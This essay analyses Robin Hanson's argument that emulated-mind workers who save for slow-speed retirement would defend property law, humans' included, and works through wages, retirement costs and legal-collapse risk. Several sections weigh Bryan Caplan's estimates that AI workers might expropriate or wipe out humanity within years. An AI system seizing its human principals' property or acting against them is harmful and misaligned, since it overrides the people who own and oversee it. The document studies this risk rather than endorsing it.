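# Would AI workers with savings defend property rights, including those of humans?

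## Hanson's argument that humans could live as the retirees of an AI economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that humans could live well in an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Humans would earn no wages and would live on income from property, as many retired people do now. They would depend on the workers to respect their ownership of it. In Hanson's main scenario, the workers are software copies of human minds, so numerous that their pay barely covers the cost of running them. The worry is that this enormous population of poor workers would take the property of the humans, who would be a small, idle and wealthy minority. Part of Hanson's reply is that the workers have their own interest in respecting property, because they retire too, and their retirees rely on the same legal and financial system as the humans.

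### Emulations and copying

An emulation, or "em", is a human mind that runs as software. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes technicians making one by scanning a person's brain in detail and building a computer model with the same wiring. If the model of each small part is good enough, the whole should behave as the original brain would, with the same habits and skills. Nobody needs to understand how the brain thinks. In the article *If Uploads Come First*, which used the older word "upload", Hanson (1994) compared the process to porting software, since a programmer who understands the programming language can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program itself.

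That is why he thinks ems might arrive before anyone designs a human-level AI from scratch, and his scenario assumes they do. His confidence in it is modest. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition.

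An em needs a computer with energy, cooling, space and upkeep, but no food. It can run faster or slower than a biological brain, at a hardware cost roughly proportional to its speed. Of an em's features, the ability to be copied matters most to the economy. An operator can load an existing em onto blank hardware to create a second em with exactly the same memories and mental habits, and the two then develop separately. A company that wants a thousand programmers can find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times.

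### Why pay falls towards running cost

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She has no strong feelings about whether more minds like hers should exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without her possessions, her spouse or her job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on that wage. If the wage is high enough, she agrees even if the copy must start life repaying a loan for its own brain and body.

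The same reasoning applies to further copies. She, or any lawyer who thinks as she does, keeps making copies until the wage falls to the lowest income at which another copy still seems worthwhile. This happens even if most uploads find the idea repellent, because a few willing ones can fill the market. Many of the original contract lawyers lose their work even though the number of contract lawyers has risen, and a large share of those now practising are copies of one person.

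Hanson gave Gizmodo the resulting wage as a sum of costs. Write *h* for the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* for the cost of training an em for the job, *N* for the number of trained copies, and *e* for whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job. Then the wage *w* is roughly

w = h + T/N + e

With a million copies of one trained em, T/N is close to zero, so if *e* is also small, the wage is close to *h*. This is a subsistence wage, meaning that it just covers the cost of running the worker. In the book, Hanson allows for somewhat more variation. He expects almost all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available.

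Economists call such an outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. It depends on two assumptions: that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Both appear in a passage from Hanson's book that Bryan Caplan reprinted at Econlib. Laws against copying could also hold wages up, though Hanson thinks these would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. If the assumptions hold, even the most talented ems earn no premium, because they are as easy to copy as any others.

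Poverty of this kind need not involve hunger, sickness or grime. An em's surroundings are virtual, and comfortable ones cost little. But an em's wage is far too low to keep a human alive, so humans cannot compete for the jobs.

### Why humans could start out rich

Humans may not have to work for a living. They own everything the em economy grows from, and Hanson infers that as a group they could keep substantial wealth in land, shares, bonds and patents. The owners of those assets gain when labour becomes cheap and output rises sharply.

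Humans' share of total wealth still falls, because ems and em firms accumulate wealth faster, but a human's fortune can grow rapidly even as its share shrinks. Suppose the whole economy doubles every month and a human's investments double every two months. After a year, the investments are worth 64 times as much, but the economy is 4,096 times its old size, so the owner's share has fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was.

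The qualification "as a group" matters because somebody whose only asset is the ability to work loses it. Since 1994 Hanson has advised people to diversify out of wages ahead of time. He also suggested then that if politicians had to act, they should tax uploads and compensate the losers, not forbid copying. In his picture of humans doing well, most people could stop working and grow richer if most held shares in firms that lend to uploads and a large part of upload wages went on repayments. Some of these human rentiers (people who live on property and do no paid work) would therefore be the workers' creditors through their shares.

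Caplan disputes much of the book, but in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* he reports reaching near-complete agreement with Hanson that humans will keep consuming well above subsistence, while intelligent machines will vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to subsist.

### The speed of the em economy

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said the typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience almost three years in each calendar day. An em that goes on working has a useful career of perhaps a century of subjective time, or about five weeks of calendar time, before its mind grows too inflexible to compete with younger ems. It must then retire to a slower speed, which is much cheaper to run.

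Most ems never get that far because they are what Hanson calls spurs, copies made to do a short task and then end or retire within hours.

Hanson estimates that the economy as a whole would double every few weeks, and he uses one month as the book's working figure. He supports this partly with the time present-day factories would need to produce their own mass in new machinery, and partly with a historical pattern. Farming societies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies far faster again, so another jump of similar proportions would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson calls the historical pattern a weak clue. Caplan, in a second post at Econlib (2016), considers it worthless. He also objects to the factory estimate, arguing that zoning rules, scarce resources and ordinary mishaps would slow everything down. He would be amazed if ems even doubled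 the world's annual growth rate.

Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. He does not claim to foresee what may follow.

### A shared law before shared values

The idea that humans should look to common institutions for their safety predates the book. In 1994 Hanson asked what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He compared them to short people, who could in principle rise up and kill all the tall people. Short people don't do this because blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. They also have close friends who are tall.

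Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to trade and borrow through the same institutions. He thought it unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

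Hanson restated the point more generally in 2009, in "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his undergraduates what kind of robots they would like in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones of low status. The experts at a workshop he had just attended would accept highly capable robots, and mostly agreed that what mattered was giving them the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something.

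Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they know and like, a market for their skills, cheap goods, and safety for themselves and their belongings. They would not look for a nation of stupid and sickly people to feel superior to, and they would probably not study international survey data on the inhabitants' values. If they were choosing a country to retire in, they would care less whether the locals valued their skills, but just as much about friends, low prices and safety from theft.

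Hanson compares humans living among vastly more capable robots to a person choosing where to retire. They have few skills to sell, so they need the robots to respect their property rights. He thinks humans could enjoy a long and prosperous future if the robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. He grants that robots that want the same crowded hiking trails are a nuisance and that very unhappy ones might revolt, but he treats these problems as secondary.

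One reader commented on the post that a builder who can make robots value obeying the law could presumably give them other values too. That may be so, but Hanson thinks a law that suits all parties is the thing most worth creating and preserving. Such a law can keep the peace among agents who want quite different things.

Hanson later tried the comparison on about 70 retired people in a talk at his university's lifelong learning institute, which he described in another Overcoming Bias post, *Retiring Humans*. They quickly saw the likeness between their own situation and that of a retiring species, but many still believed that only empathy stops everyone else from killing retirees and taking their possessions. Hanson complained that people find it hard to appreciate the economic reasons for respecting property.

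### The passage on retirees and its premises

Hanson develops the argument most fully in *The Age of Em*, where he calls it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the new world. He writes that people today do not kill all the retirees and take their property partly because doing so would shake the legal, financial and political order that everybody depends on, and partly because working people have many direct social ties to retirees.

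Hanson then concedes that the comparison is imperfect. People who work today expect to be old one day, so anyone who robs pensioners is attacking a group they expect to join. Ems do not expect to become human. Any interest they have in protecting human property must therefore be indirect, and Hanson bases it on em retirees, who are "vulnerable in similar ways". A working em who expects to retire needs a legal order that protects owners who no longer produce anything. If that same order protects humans, expropriating them (taking their property without consent or full compensation) puts the em's own retirement at risk.

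Hanson concludes only that ems may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans if ems and humans rely on the same or closely interconnected legal, financial and political systems, and if ems keep many direct social ties to humans. Caplan took this as reassurance, and Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a reasonable hope is quite different from "don't worry".

Hanson does not set out the economic half of the argument as a list, but it needs four premises:

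1. Some AI workers save and retire.
2. They hold enough property to care about.
3. Owners gain more from secure title than from a seizure.
4. Human property and AI property stand or fall together.

Hanson's account of careers supports the claim that some workers retire, because ems outlive their usefulness and retiring to a slower speed is very cheap. He says much less about how much wealth these retirees would lose if nobody honoured their title to it any longer. The premise about secure title depends on how that loss compares with a share of the loot. It doesn't require affection for anybody, since the short people in his 1994 example spare the tall ones out of fear for themselves.

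If AI property can be secure when human property is not, the other premises protect only AI owners. AI workers could save, value their savings and defend property law on their own behalf, and still decide that it no longer covers humans. Hanson's advice to integrate and mix em and human institutions addresses this possibility.

Social ties could also restrain AI workers, even those who own nothing. The first ems would remember human lives and human friends. But Hanson also places most humans far from the em cities and expects ems to feel gratitude towards them but not respect. For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour of a human friend's time would last about six weeks. Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, reported that Caplan, debating Hanson in New York in 2016, sketched Hanson's scenario as one in which perhaps "the first five generations of robots"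 spare humanity out of leftover gratitude. If gratitude does fade like that, humans' safety would depend more on the workers' own interest in upholding the law.

### The view that subsistence workers have too little to defend

The rival view shares most of Hanson's economics but reaches the opposite conclusion. If competition holds AI workers' pay close to their running costs, they can save almost nothing. They would then lose almost nothing if property law broke down, and they could divide up human holdings, which by Hanson's own account grow fast. On this view, the workers' poverty undermines the second premise, and they would gain more from seizing property than from keeping property rights secure.

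The loans in Hanson's 1994 article strengthen the objection. A copy that still owes money for its own brain and body would gain if nobody enforced contracts, because its debt would disappear, and its creditors would include human investors.

Caplan holds that humans keep all the wealth and that "ems own nothing", a remark Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Caplan does not infer that humans are in danger, because he expects people to copy only the most docile workers. If he is right, human property may be safe, but the ems' savings would not be the reason. Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

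Alexander's doubt is milder and more practical. He writes that saving enough for retirement on a subsistence wage "sounds difficult", but describes two ways it might work. Thousands of copies could pool their savings for the benefit of one, or a single em could run more slowly until the interest on a very small sum pays for its hardware.

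## What slow-speed retirement costs and how long the law must last

Hanson's comparison between humans and em retirees only works if ems can afford to retire. By his estimates they can, because a retired em can run slowly, and its running cost falls almost in proportion to its speed. But a slow em experiences very little time in each calendar year, so the law that protects its savings may have to last a long time for the em to experience a retirement of meaningful length.

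### Why a slower mind costs less

An em's main costs are computation and memory. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) compares two ems to show how these costs depend on speed. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power and pays about twice as much for it. She uses about as much memory as he does, since the contents of a brain take up the same room at any speed. So as long as computation is most of the cost, an em that halves its speed roughly halves its costs.

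As a formula, this is

cost = k(v + v₀)

where v is the em's speed, k is the price of the computing needed for each unit of speed, and v₀ is the speed at which memory costs as much as computation. Well above v₀, cost is proportional to speed. At v₀ itself, an em that halves its speed saves only a quarter of its bill, and halving again saves a sixth of what remains. Going slower soon stops being worthwhile.

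Hanson calls this floor the "base" speed. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he puts it at about one ten-billionth of human speed (10⁻¹⁰), using estimates that Grace prepared for him at the research group AI Impacts. Plausible values run from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 100 million. These figures assume present-day technology, but Hanson hopes they will remain a useful guide because the ratio between the two costs has changed little in four decades.

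At the other end, cost stays proportional to speed up to roughly a million times human speed, as Hanson explains in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. Many parts of a brain work at once, so adding parallel hardware can speed up an em until the speed of signals or circuits becomes the limit. Neurons send signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If it takes 10,000 circuit cycles to compute one neuron's firing, the em can run about a million times faster than a human. Expensive energy or cooling would lower the limit.

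With the middle estimate for the floor, cost changes in step with speed across a 10¹⁶-fold range of speeds. In the opening summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson claims this only from a millionth to a million times human speed, which is still a factor of a trillion.

### Why an em would stop working

An em's hardware is replaceable, so worn-out parts need not end its career. But its mind grows less flexible, and Hanson expects this to end most careers after about a subjective century, though the summary on his book site allows for a few centuries.

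This rests on a general hypothesis that systems which adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist, thinks this is wrong about software. Linux began as a way to run Unix on one type of personal computer, and after decades of patching it runs much of the internet and is the basis for Android's kernel. Lemire says it has become thousands of times more flexible. Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, that such systems grow large and old because their core architecture happens to suit a stable problem, so people can keep adding to them without changing the core. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again.

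That is a reasonable answer about software, though it leaves open how long the architecture of a human brain would remain good enough for em work. People's minds become less fluid with age, but nobody has observed one with two centuries of experience. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses an apparent exception to his rule. Generalist species seem to keep their ability to adapt over eons, and he suspects that preserving it has continually taken a lot of resources. If engineers found a cheap way to keep ems flexible, ems would not have to retire and would lose that reason for wanting idle owners to be safe.

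An em that can no longer support itself by working can end or live on its savings. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason magazine, mentions a third option, which is to go into storage and wake up occasionally to see what has happened. A stored em pays only for memory, which is half the price of running at the floor speed, where memory and computation cost the same. But it needs its owners' title to the storage to be just as secure.

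### What a small saving margin buys

Suppose an em's pay exceeds its running cost by a share s, its saving margin. (Which ems would have such a margin at all is a separate question.) The em invests the surplus continuously for a time T at interest rate r. If its running cost at working speed is C, its savings grow to

W = sC(e^(rT) − 1)/r

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. After it retires, the em spends the interest and leaves the capital alone. The interest is rW, so the r in the denominator cancels, and the em has an income of sC(e^(rT) − 1). Since running cost is proportional to speed, this income pays for running forever at a fraction

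f = s(e^(rT) − 1)

of working speed. If the interest rate equals the economy's growth rate and the em saves for exactly one doubling time, then e^(rT) is 2 and f is simply s.

For example, an em that works at 1,000 times human speed and saves 1% of its income can retire permanently after one doubling time. It can then run at 1% of its working speed, which is still 10 times human speed.

One doubling time suits the example because it is about as long as an em's career. At 1,000 times human speed, a month is about 83 subjective years, close to the century-long career that Hanson mentions. He expects that speed to be typical partly because slower ems' jobs would change before their careers ended.

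Retiring at slower speeds is very cheap. With monthly doubling, an em could buy a permanent income for running at human speed with about 44 subjective days' worth of its working costs. Running at the floor speed would take less than one subjective millisecond's worth, or about eight subjective seconds' worth if the floor is as high as a millionth of human speed.

The formula assumes that interest rates and the prices of hardware, energy and space stay constant, that investments carry no fees, taxes or losses, and that the em never draws on its savings early. Its result also depends heavily on fast growth. If the same em saved for the same month in an economy that doubled once a year, it could retire at only about 0.6 times human speed. With a doubling time of 15 years, roughly that of the industrial economy, it could retire at about a twenty-fifth of human speed. Both retirements are much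 slower than the first one, but still far above the floor.

A retiree who spends all its interest keeps the same wealth while everyone else's grows, so its share of the economy halves every month. If it reinvests half the interest, it must start at 5 times human speed instead of 10. It gets back to 10 after two months and could afford 320 times human speed after a year, though its share of the economy would still shrink.

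The shrinking share matters if property brings political influence. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and speed-weighted votes might work better. Suppose every worker had a career of one doubling time and then retired at 1% of working speed. In a population that doubles at the same rate as the economy, there would be about as many retirees as workers, but the retirees would cast only about 1% of the speed-weighted vote. They would also have trouble organising. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, who have little wealth or status, respond slowly and are not much use as allies. Other ems can usually ignore them. If the law protects these retirees, it will mostly be because working ems want it to.

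### How much experience a lasting law provides

Let λ be the chance, in each calendar year, of a legal collapse after which nobody honours the retirees' title to their savings. If λ is small and constant, the average wait for a collapse is about 1/λ years, so a retiree running at speed v can expect about v/λ subjective years. (This counts only the legal risk and ignores everything else that could kill an em.)

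| Speed relative to a human | Experience in one calendar year | Expected subjective life at λ = 1% | Expected subjective life at λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 100 years | 10 years |
| One millionth | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One ten-billionth | 3 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

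The last row suggests that the "indefinite life" of the cheapest retirees would contain very little experience. An em that had run at the floor speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year. Grace comments that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". If the em economy lasted a thousand years, the retiree would experience about three seconds of it and then live under whatever followed.

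Faster retirees still need the law to last a very long time. An em at 10 times human speed needs five calendar years of secure property to enjoy 50 subjective years of retirement. The workers around it experience those five years as 5,000 years, or about 50 working careers. A human who hopes to live another 40 years needs the law to hold for 40,000 of the workers' subjective years.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the subjective lifespans of humans and slow retirees depend mainly on the stability of em civilisation, because a collapse or a big revolution could kill them. If the em era ends after a year or two, as he expects, an em that retired at its start and ran at 10 times human speed would have had only 10 or 20 subjective years of retirement. Most of the retirement it had saved for, and the rest of most human lives, would depend on whether claims from the em era were still recognised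 in the next one.

A working em is much less exposed. Even if λ is 0.5, meaning the law lasts two years on average, the chance that it collapses during a career of a tenth of a year is only about 5%. An em that expects to be erased at the end of its career could reasonably ignore the danger. But an em that wants a subjective century of retirement at 10 times human speed needs the law to hold for another 10 calendar years, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

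### Whether a risky retirement is worth saving for

A worker who expects the law to fail might spend its surplus on a little more time at full speed and then end, instead of saving. It would then have no retirement to protect. Ems may find this choice easier than humans would, since Hanson expects them to fear the death of a particular copy much less than people do.

How likely must a collapse be before saving stops making sense? Suppose an em has savings W, and one subjective year of running costs k. If it spends everything at once, it buys W/k subjective years. If it lives on the interest, it gets rW/k subjective years in each calendar year until the law fails, which takes 1/λ calendar years on average. Its expected total is therefore

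(r/λ) × (W/k)

Living on the interest gives more expected experience than spending the money immediately whenever r is greater than λ. If the economy doubles every month and the interest rate equals its growth rate, r is about 8.3 per year. Retirement is then the better choice unless the em expects the law to fail within about 44 days. At λ = 0.5 per year, retirement gives nearly 17 times as much expected experience.

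So in Hanson's scenario, a legal order that looks fragile to a human could still be stable enough for saving to make sense for an em. The result reverses if growth is slow: with a doubling time of 15 years and the same λ, living on the interest gives less than a tenth as much experience as spending immediately.

This comparison assumes that a subjective year is worth as much at low speed as at high speed. An em might disagree, because its working friends would seem to race ahead of it, although retiring with its whole team, as Hanson expects many ems to do, would help. The calculation also ignores any special dislike of uncertainty. But it suggests that legal risk alone need not put ems off saving if the economy grows as fast as Hanson thinks.

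Fragile law weakens an AI's reason to defend the law more than it weakens its reason to save. Take the retiree at 10 times human speed again. Reducing λ from 2% to 1% raises its expected subjective life from 500 to 1,000 years. If the same effort reduces λ from 51% to 50%, the retiree gains less than five months, because the law is still likely to fail soon. Retirees therefore have the most to gain from protecting a legal order that already works well, and they are less likely to rescue one that is falling apart.

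### Caplan's calculation of the risk to humans

Bryan Caplan thinks the speed of em life undermines Hanson's hope. In his review of the book, he supposed each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Since ems live through millennia in a human year, he put the chance at around 40% per human year. He offered the 0.5% as an example and gave no evidence for it.

Caplan's multiplication is right, though he doesn't say how many generations he counted. His answer implies about 100. The chance that all of them leave human property alone is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one does not is about 39%.

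The number of generations is more doubtful. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, so 100 generations a year would last only 10 subjective years each. A length of 25 years is more natural if a generation means the gap between parents and children, and closer to 100 years if it means a whole working career. The table shows how much this choice matters, and its last column gives the risk per generation that would keep the yearly risk at 1%.

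| Subjective years per generation | Generations per calendar year | Yearly risk at 0.5% per generation | Risk per generation for a yearly risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 0.1% |

Even the most favorable of these figures is bad for somebody with decades to live. At a yearly risk of 5%, humans have about a one in eight chance of keeping their property for 40 years. At 1%, the chance is about two in three. With Caplan's 100 generations a year, a 1% yearly risk would require expropriation to happen no more than about once in 10,000 generations. At 10 subjective years each, that is 100,000 years of em history, about ten times as long as humans have farmed.

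Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is 0.5%, no matter how many earlier generations have left humans alone. Real generations would inherit laws, habits and grudges from one another, which could make the yearly risk much lower. Suppose there is a 95% chance that em institutions are strong enough that no generation takes human property, and a 5% chance that they are so weak that each generation has a 10% chance of taking it. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 5%, because the outcome depends almost entirely on which kind of institutions the ems have. Each generation that leaves human property alone is evidence that the institutions are strong.

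Inheritance can also increase the risk. In a short assessment at Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that the risk would probably rise over time, because ems would develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few of their own generations. He sees these as preconditions for "ugly – and plausibly genocidal – group conflict", made worse because a few humans who contribute nothing would own most of the wealth. If the risk per generation began at 0.5% and climbed steadily to 1.5% over 100 generations, the yearly risk would be about 63%.

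Hanson's views give this some support. In his Overcoming Bias post on decay, he includes empires and legal systems among the things that age, and says that most complex systems become more likely to die as time passes. An em legal system that had adapted to thousands of years of disputes might become brittle, just as the retired minds did.

Legal risk may not follow subjective time, though. A revolution might come from boredom or drifting loyalties, which build up as minds experience time, but it might also come from new technology or a shift in economic power, which depend more on how much the economy has grown. If the economy doubles monthly, a 0.5% risk per doubling adds up to about 6% a year. Hanson points out that this growth would look slow to typical ems, whose world would seem more stable to them than ours does to us. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, while an em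 running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 83 years between doublings. If the threat to property comes from economic upheaval, property should be much safer over an em generation than over a human generation of the same subjective length.

Hanson did not dispute Caplan's arithmetic. He replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered a hope and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, even if humans survived it.

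Caplan replied at Econlib, "Never mind 'guarantees'", and said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era. He asked Hanson whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. Caplan overstated his own result, since 40% is less than an even chance and the original figure was for expropriation, which people can survive. But his question is fair, because calling something a hope doesn't establish how likely it is. If the hope must hold through dozens of generations a year, we would need a reason to think the risk in each one is tiny.

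Caplan does not expect the disaster, because he thinks people would copy more docile minds than the ordinary human ones his calculation assumes. But he also believes the global economy will never double even once a year, and if he is right, ems would gain less from saving than Hanson imagines. With interest equal to growth, r would be below 0.7, so at λ = 0.5 living on the interest would give at most about 1.4 times as much expected experience as spending the savings at once.

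Hanson's hope depends a good deal on how fast the workers expect to run in retirement. An em that retires at 100 times human speed lives a subjective century in one calendar year and could do without the law after that. Ems that retire at about human speed need the law to last for decades, just as humans do. In the example with one doubling time, those ems had a saving margin of only 0.1%, so the retirees whose needs are closest to those of humans would also be among the ones with the least property.

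## How much a worker on a subsistence wage can own

A worker on a subsistence wage can still own property, so a low wage alone does not support the objection that such workers have nothing to defend. An em could get money from ordinary wages, better-paid scarce skills, and assets it already holds. Hanson's argument about copying implies that the wage of the last copy hired falls to roughly what the copy costs to run. Scarce skills might still earn a premium for somebody, and an em that owns shares gets the same return on them as a human does, however little its labour is worth.

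### Who collects the surplus

Even a talented em's pay falls towards its running cost if anyone who wants more copies can make them. Anyone who controls the copying can keep the skill scarce and collect the premium. In 1994 Hanson suggested that some families of copies would decide centrally whether to make more copies, to keep prices up, so individual copies could no longer copy themselves at will. His book calls all the copies of one original human a clan. In *The Future of Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate most product categories now. Such a clan could charge more than its members cost to run, but the members might not receive any of the extra money.

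Other people have claims on the surplus too. Whoever paid to train the first copy will want that money back, so the price of the labour may stay well above running cost until they recover it. The original may also have lent the copy its start-up money, an arrangement Hanson thinks could work more like a joint investment than a simple loan. Anyone who owns an em outright can take everything beyond its upkeep. A free worker can save only what is left after the other claims are paid.

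A copy in debt has a reason to welcome a collapse of contract law, but its relatives may not. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse credit to any upload if another copy in its family has deliberately defaulted, or might lend only to the family as a whole. A family that relies on loans to create new members would then suffer if its existing members stopped paying.

An AI worker's pay can't stay below its running cost for long, because nobody would keep running it at a loss. The fall in wages that Barnett (2025) warns of in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more worrying for humans, who can't cut their living costs the way software can. Peter McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book, asks whether em wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. He thinks Hanson hints at 50%, and says the difference feels important to him.

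The size of the margin also affects how long an em needs the law to last. The em in the earlier example, with a margin of 1%, could retire at 10 times human speed and would need the law to last ten years for a subjective century of retirement. With a margin of 50%, it could retire at 500 times human speed. It would have fifty times as much property, but would need the law to last only 73 days for the same subjective century.

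Governments could try to raise the margin. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes argued for minimum wages and limits on copying. Hanson replied that large wage increases would prevent most uploads from existing, and found it hard to imagine regulation raising pay to more than ten times the unregulated level. Even a much smaller increase would give workers far more to save, though fewer workers would exist. Hanson told Gizmodo that higher minimum wages would also make employers more eager to use hidden copies. Such copies could hardly go to court to defend their savings.

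### Rich people with high living costs

McCluskey also questions whether ems would be poor. He thinks it is at least as plausible to describe them as rich compared with people today but with high living costs. He doesn't believe any objective unit of value could settle which description is right.

The retirement example supports his point. With monthly doubling, an em with a 1% margin ends its career owning about 1.2 subjective years' worth of its working costs. That is modest, but enough to keep it from being destitute. The em can also cut its living costs by 99% and go on living, whereas a poor peasant with a year's grain stored couldn't survive by eating a hundredth as much.

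Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor. Hanson pointed out to him that the most heavily copied uploads would have the least money per copy but belong to the richest clans, because their clans have the most members. Humans would have much higher incomes than uploads, but some humans would be poorer relative to what they need to survive. Hughes agreed that it would be a serious problem to decide whether a clan was one very rich individual or "a bazillion very poor individuals".

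A copy with no savings of its own might still defend its clan's wealth if it thinks of that wealth as partly its own.

### Four workers

The table below compares four ems at different points in their lives. It assumes they work at 1,000 times human speed in an economy that doubles every month, save 1% of their running cost, and have careers that last one doubling time (83 subjective years). Holdings are in units of running cost at working speed. The last column is for a case in which all titles become void once, the law recovers immediately, and any em still working keeps saving as before.

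| Worker | Owns now | Expects to own at retirement | Retirement speed after titles become void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that lives three hours | Nothing, or up to two minutes' worth | The same | None |
| Em halfway through its career | 6 months' worth | 1.2 years' worth | 4 times human speed, instead of 10 |
| Em with 5% of its career left | 1.1 years' worth | 1.2 years' worth | About a third of human speed |
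| Retired em | 1.2 years' worth | The same | None |

A mid-career em that loses its savings can partly replace them. An em close to obsolescence has only about four subjective years left to rebuild its savings. A retired em that loses its savings stops running unless somebody supports it, because it can no longer earn.

Spurs, the copies that last only a few hours, do most of the labor in Hanson's scenario, and many of their tasks take only a subjective hour. Hanson estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three because nobody has to keep them running afterwards, though what they learned is lost.

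In principle, a spur could still own something. If it kept a 1% margin over its three hours, it would save enough to run for just under two more minutes, and the interest on those savings would pay for about 15 minutes of experience per calendar year, indefinitely. With a 50% margin, it would get about 12 hours a year. Hanson expects some spurs to retire rather than end. But the original probably pays for the spur's hardware and takes whatever it earns, so the spur itself is likely to own nothing.

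Whether a spur protects the original's savings depends a good deal on its attitude to the original. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and a spur that thinks this way has good reason to protect those savings. A spur that cares only about its own three hours lacks that reason. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson remarks that a person who only cared about the next 24 hours wouldn't need to work or eat, and could freely betray their associates.

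The mid-career row may also overstate what a worker would own. Hanson expects most ems to be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more, because employers copy experienced workers. But in his 1994 example, the original keeps her possessions and the copy starts with nothing. A copy of a 60-year-old em might remember saving for four decades but own none of the money. If the original shared its savings equally among a thousand copies, each would get a thousandth.

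### Control over one's own copies

If the law lets ems veto copies of themselves, even a penniless em has a right over its own mind that it could lose. That right could matter more to an em than its savings. In 1994 Hanson described an upload who loses a single copy to pirates and ends up with millions of illicit copies "tortured into working as slaves". In the book, he expects most ems to fear mind theft and to respond to it with great moral outrage.

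The threat of mind theft gives many workers a reason to want some law of ownership, including spurs and debtors who would gain if other property titles were cancelled. It's a weaker reason to protect shares or land, since a state could punish mind theft severely and still confiscate them. Ems could also protect themselves without courts. Hanson mentions encryption, and artificial skulls that destroy their contents if somebody breaks in.

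### Saving or making more copies

An em with money left over could spend it on copies of itself instead of saving for retirement. If its clan then outgrew the clans of savers, most workers might soon descend from ems that preferred copies to savings.

Hanson concluded in 1994 that selection would favour neither uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves nor those who make copies simply because they like having them. The first group ends up with less wealth. The second becomes numerous for a while, but runs down its wealth and loses out later. Selection favours lineages that make whatever investments bring the highest long-term return, and copies are one investment among others. If copies earn more than shares, investors make more copies, and wages fall until the advantage disappears.

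Making copies doesn't always mean owning less. A clan that buys the hardware its copies run on owns a lot, and would lose it if nobody honoured property titles. If it rents the hardware, it owns very little.

Whether high interest rates encourage saving depends on how fast the saver runs. If money doubled every month, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 83 subjective years for its savings to double, a return of only about 0.8% per subjective year. Hanson made this point in 1994, noting that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads and make investment less attractive to them, while slower people would be much more tempted to save.

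Ems would start out with human attitudes to waiting. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argued that evolution should produce a long-term real interest rate of ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. Roughly, a child carries half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources a generation from now half as much as resources today. A mind that impatient would not be very tempted to save at 0.8%.

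Rogers' exact figure for the discount rate is doubtful. Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, notes that measured discount rates are typically above 10% a year, and reports that Robson and Szentes found "serious problems" with Rogers' model. But if people are more impatient than Rogers thought, the difficulty is worse.

Impatient ems would still want something to live on after their wages stopped, but they would put off saving for it. An em with a 1% margin that starts saving only in the last tenth of its career can retire at about 0.7 times human speed, instead of 10 times. Workers like this would own nothing for most of their careers, and those who eventually retired would need the law to last for decades.

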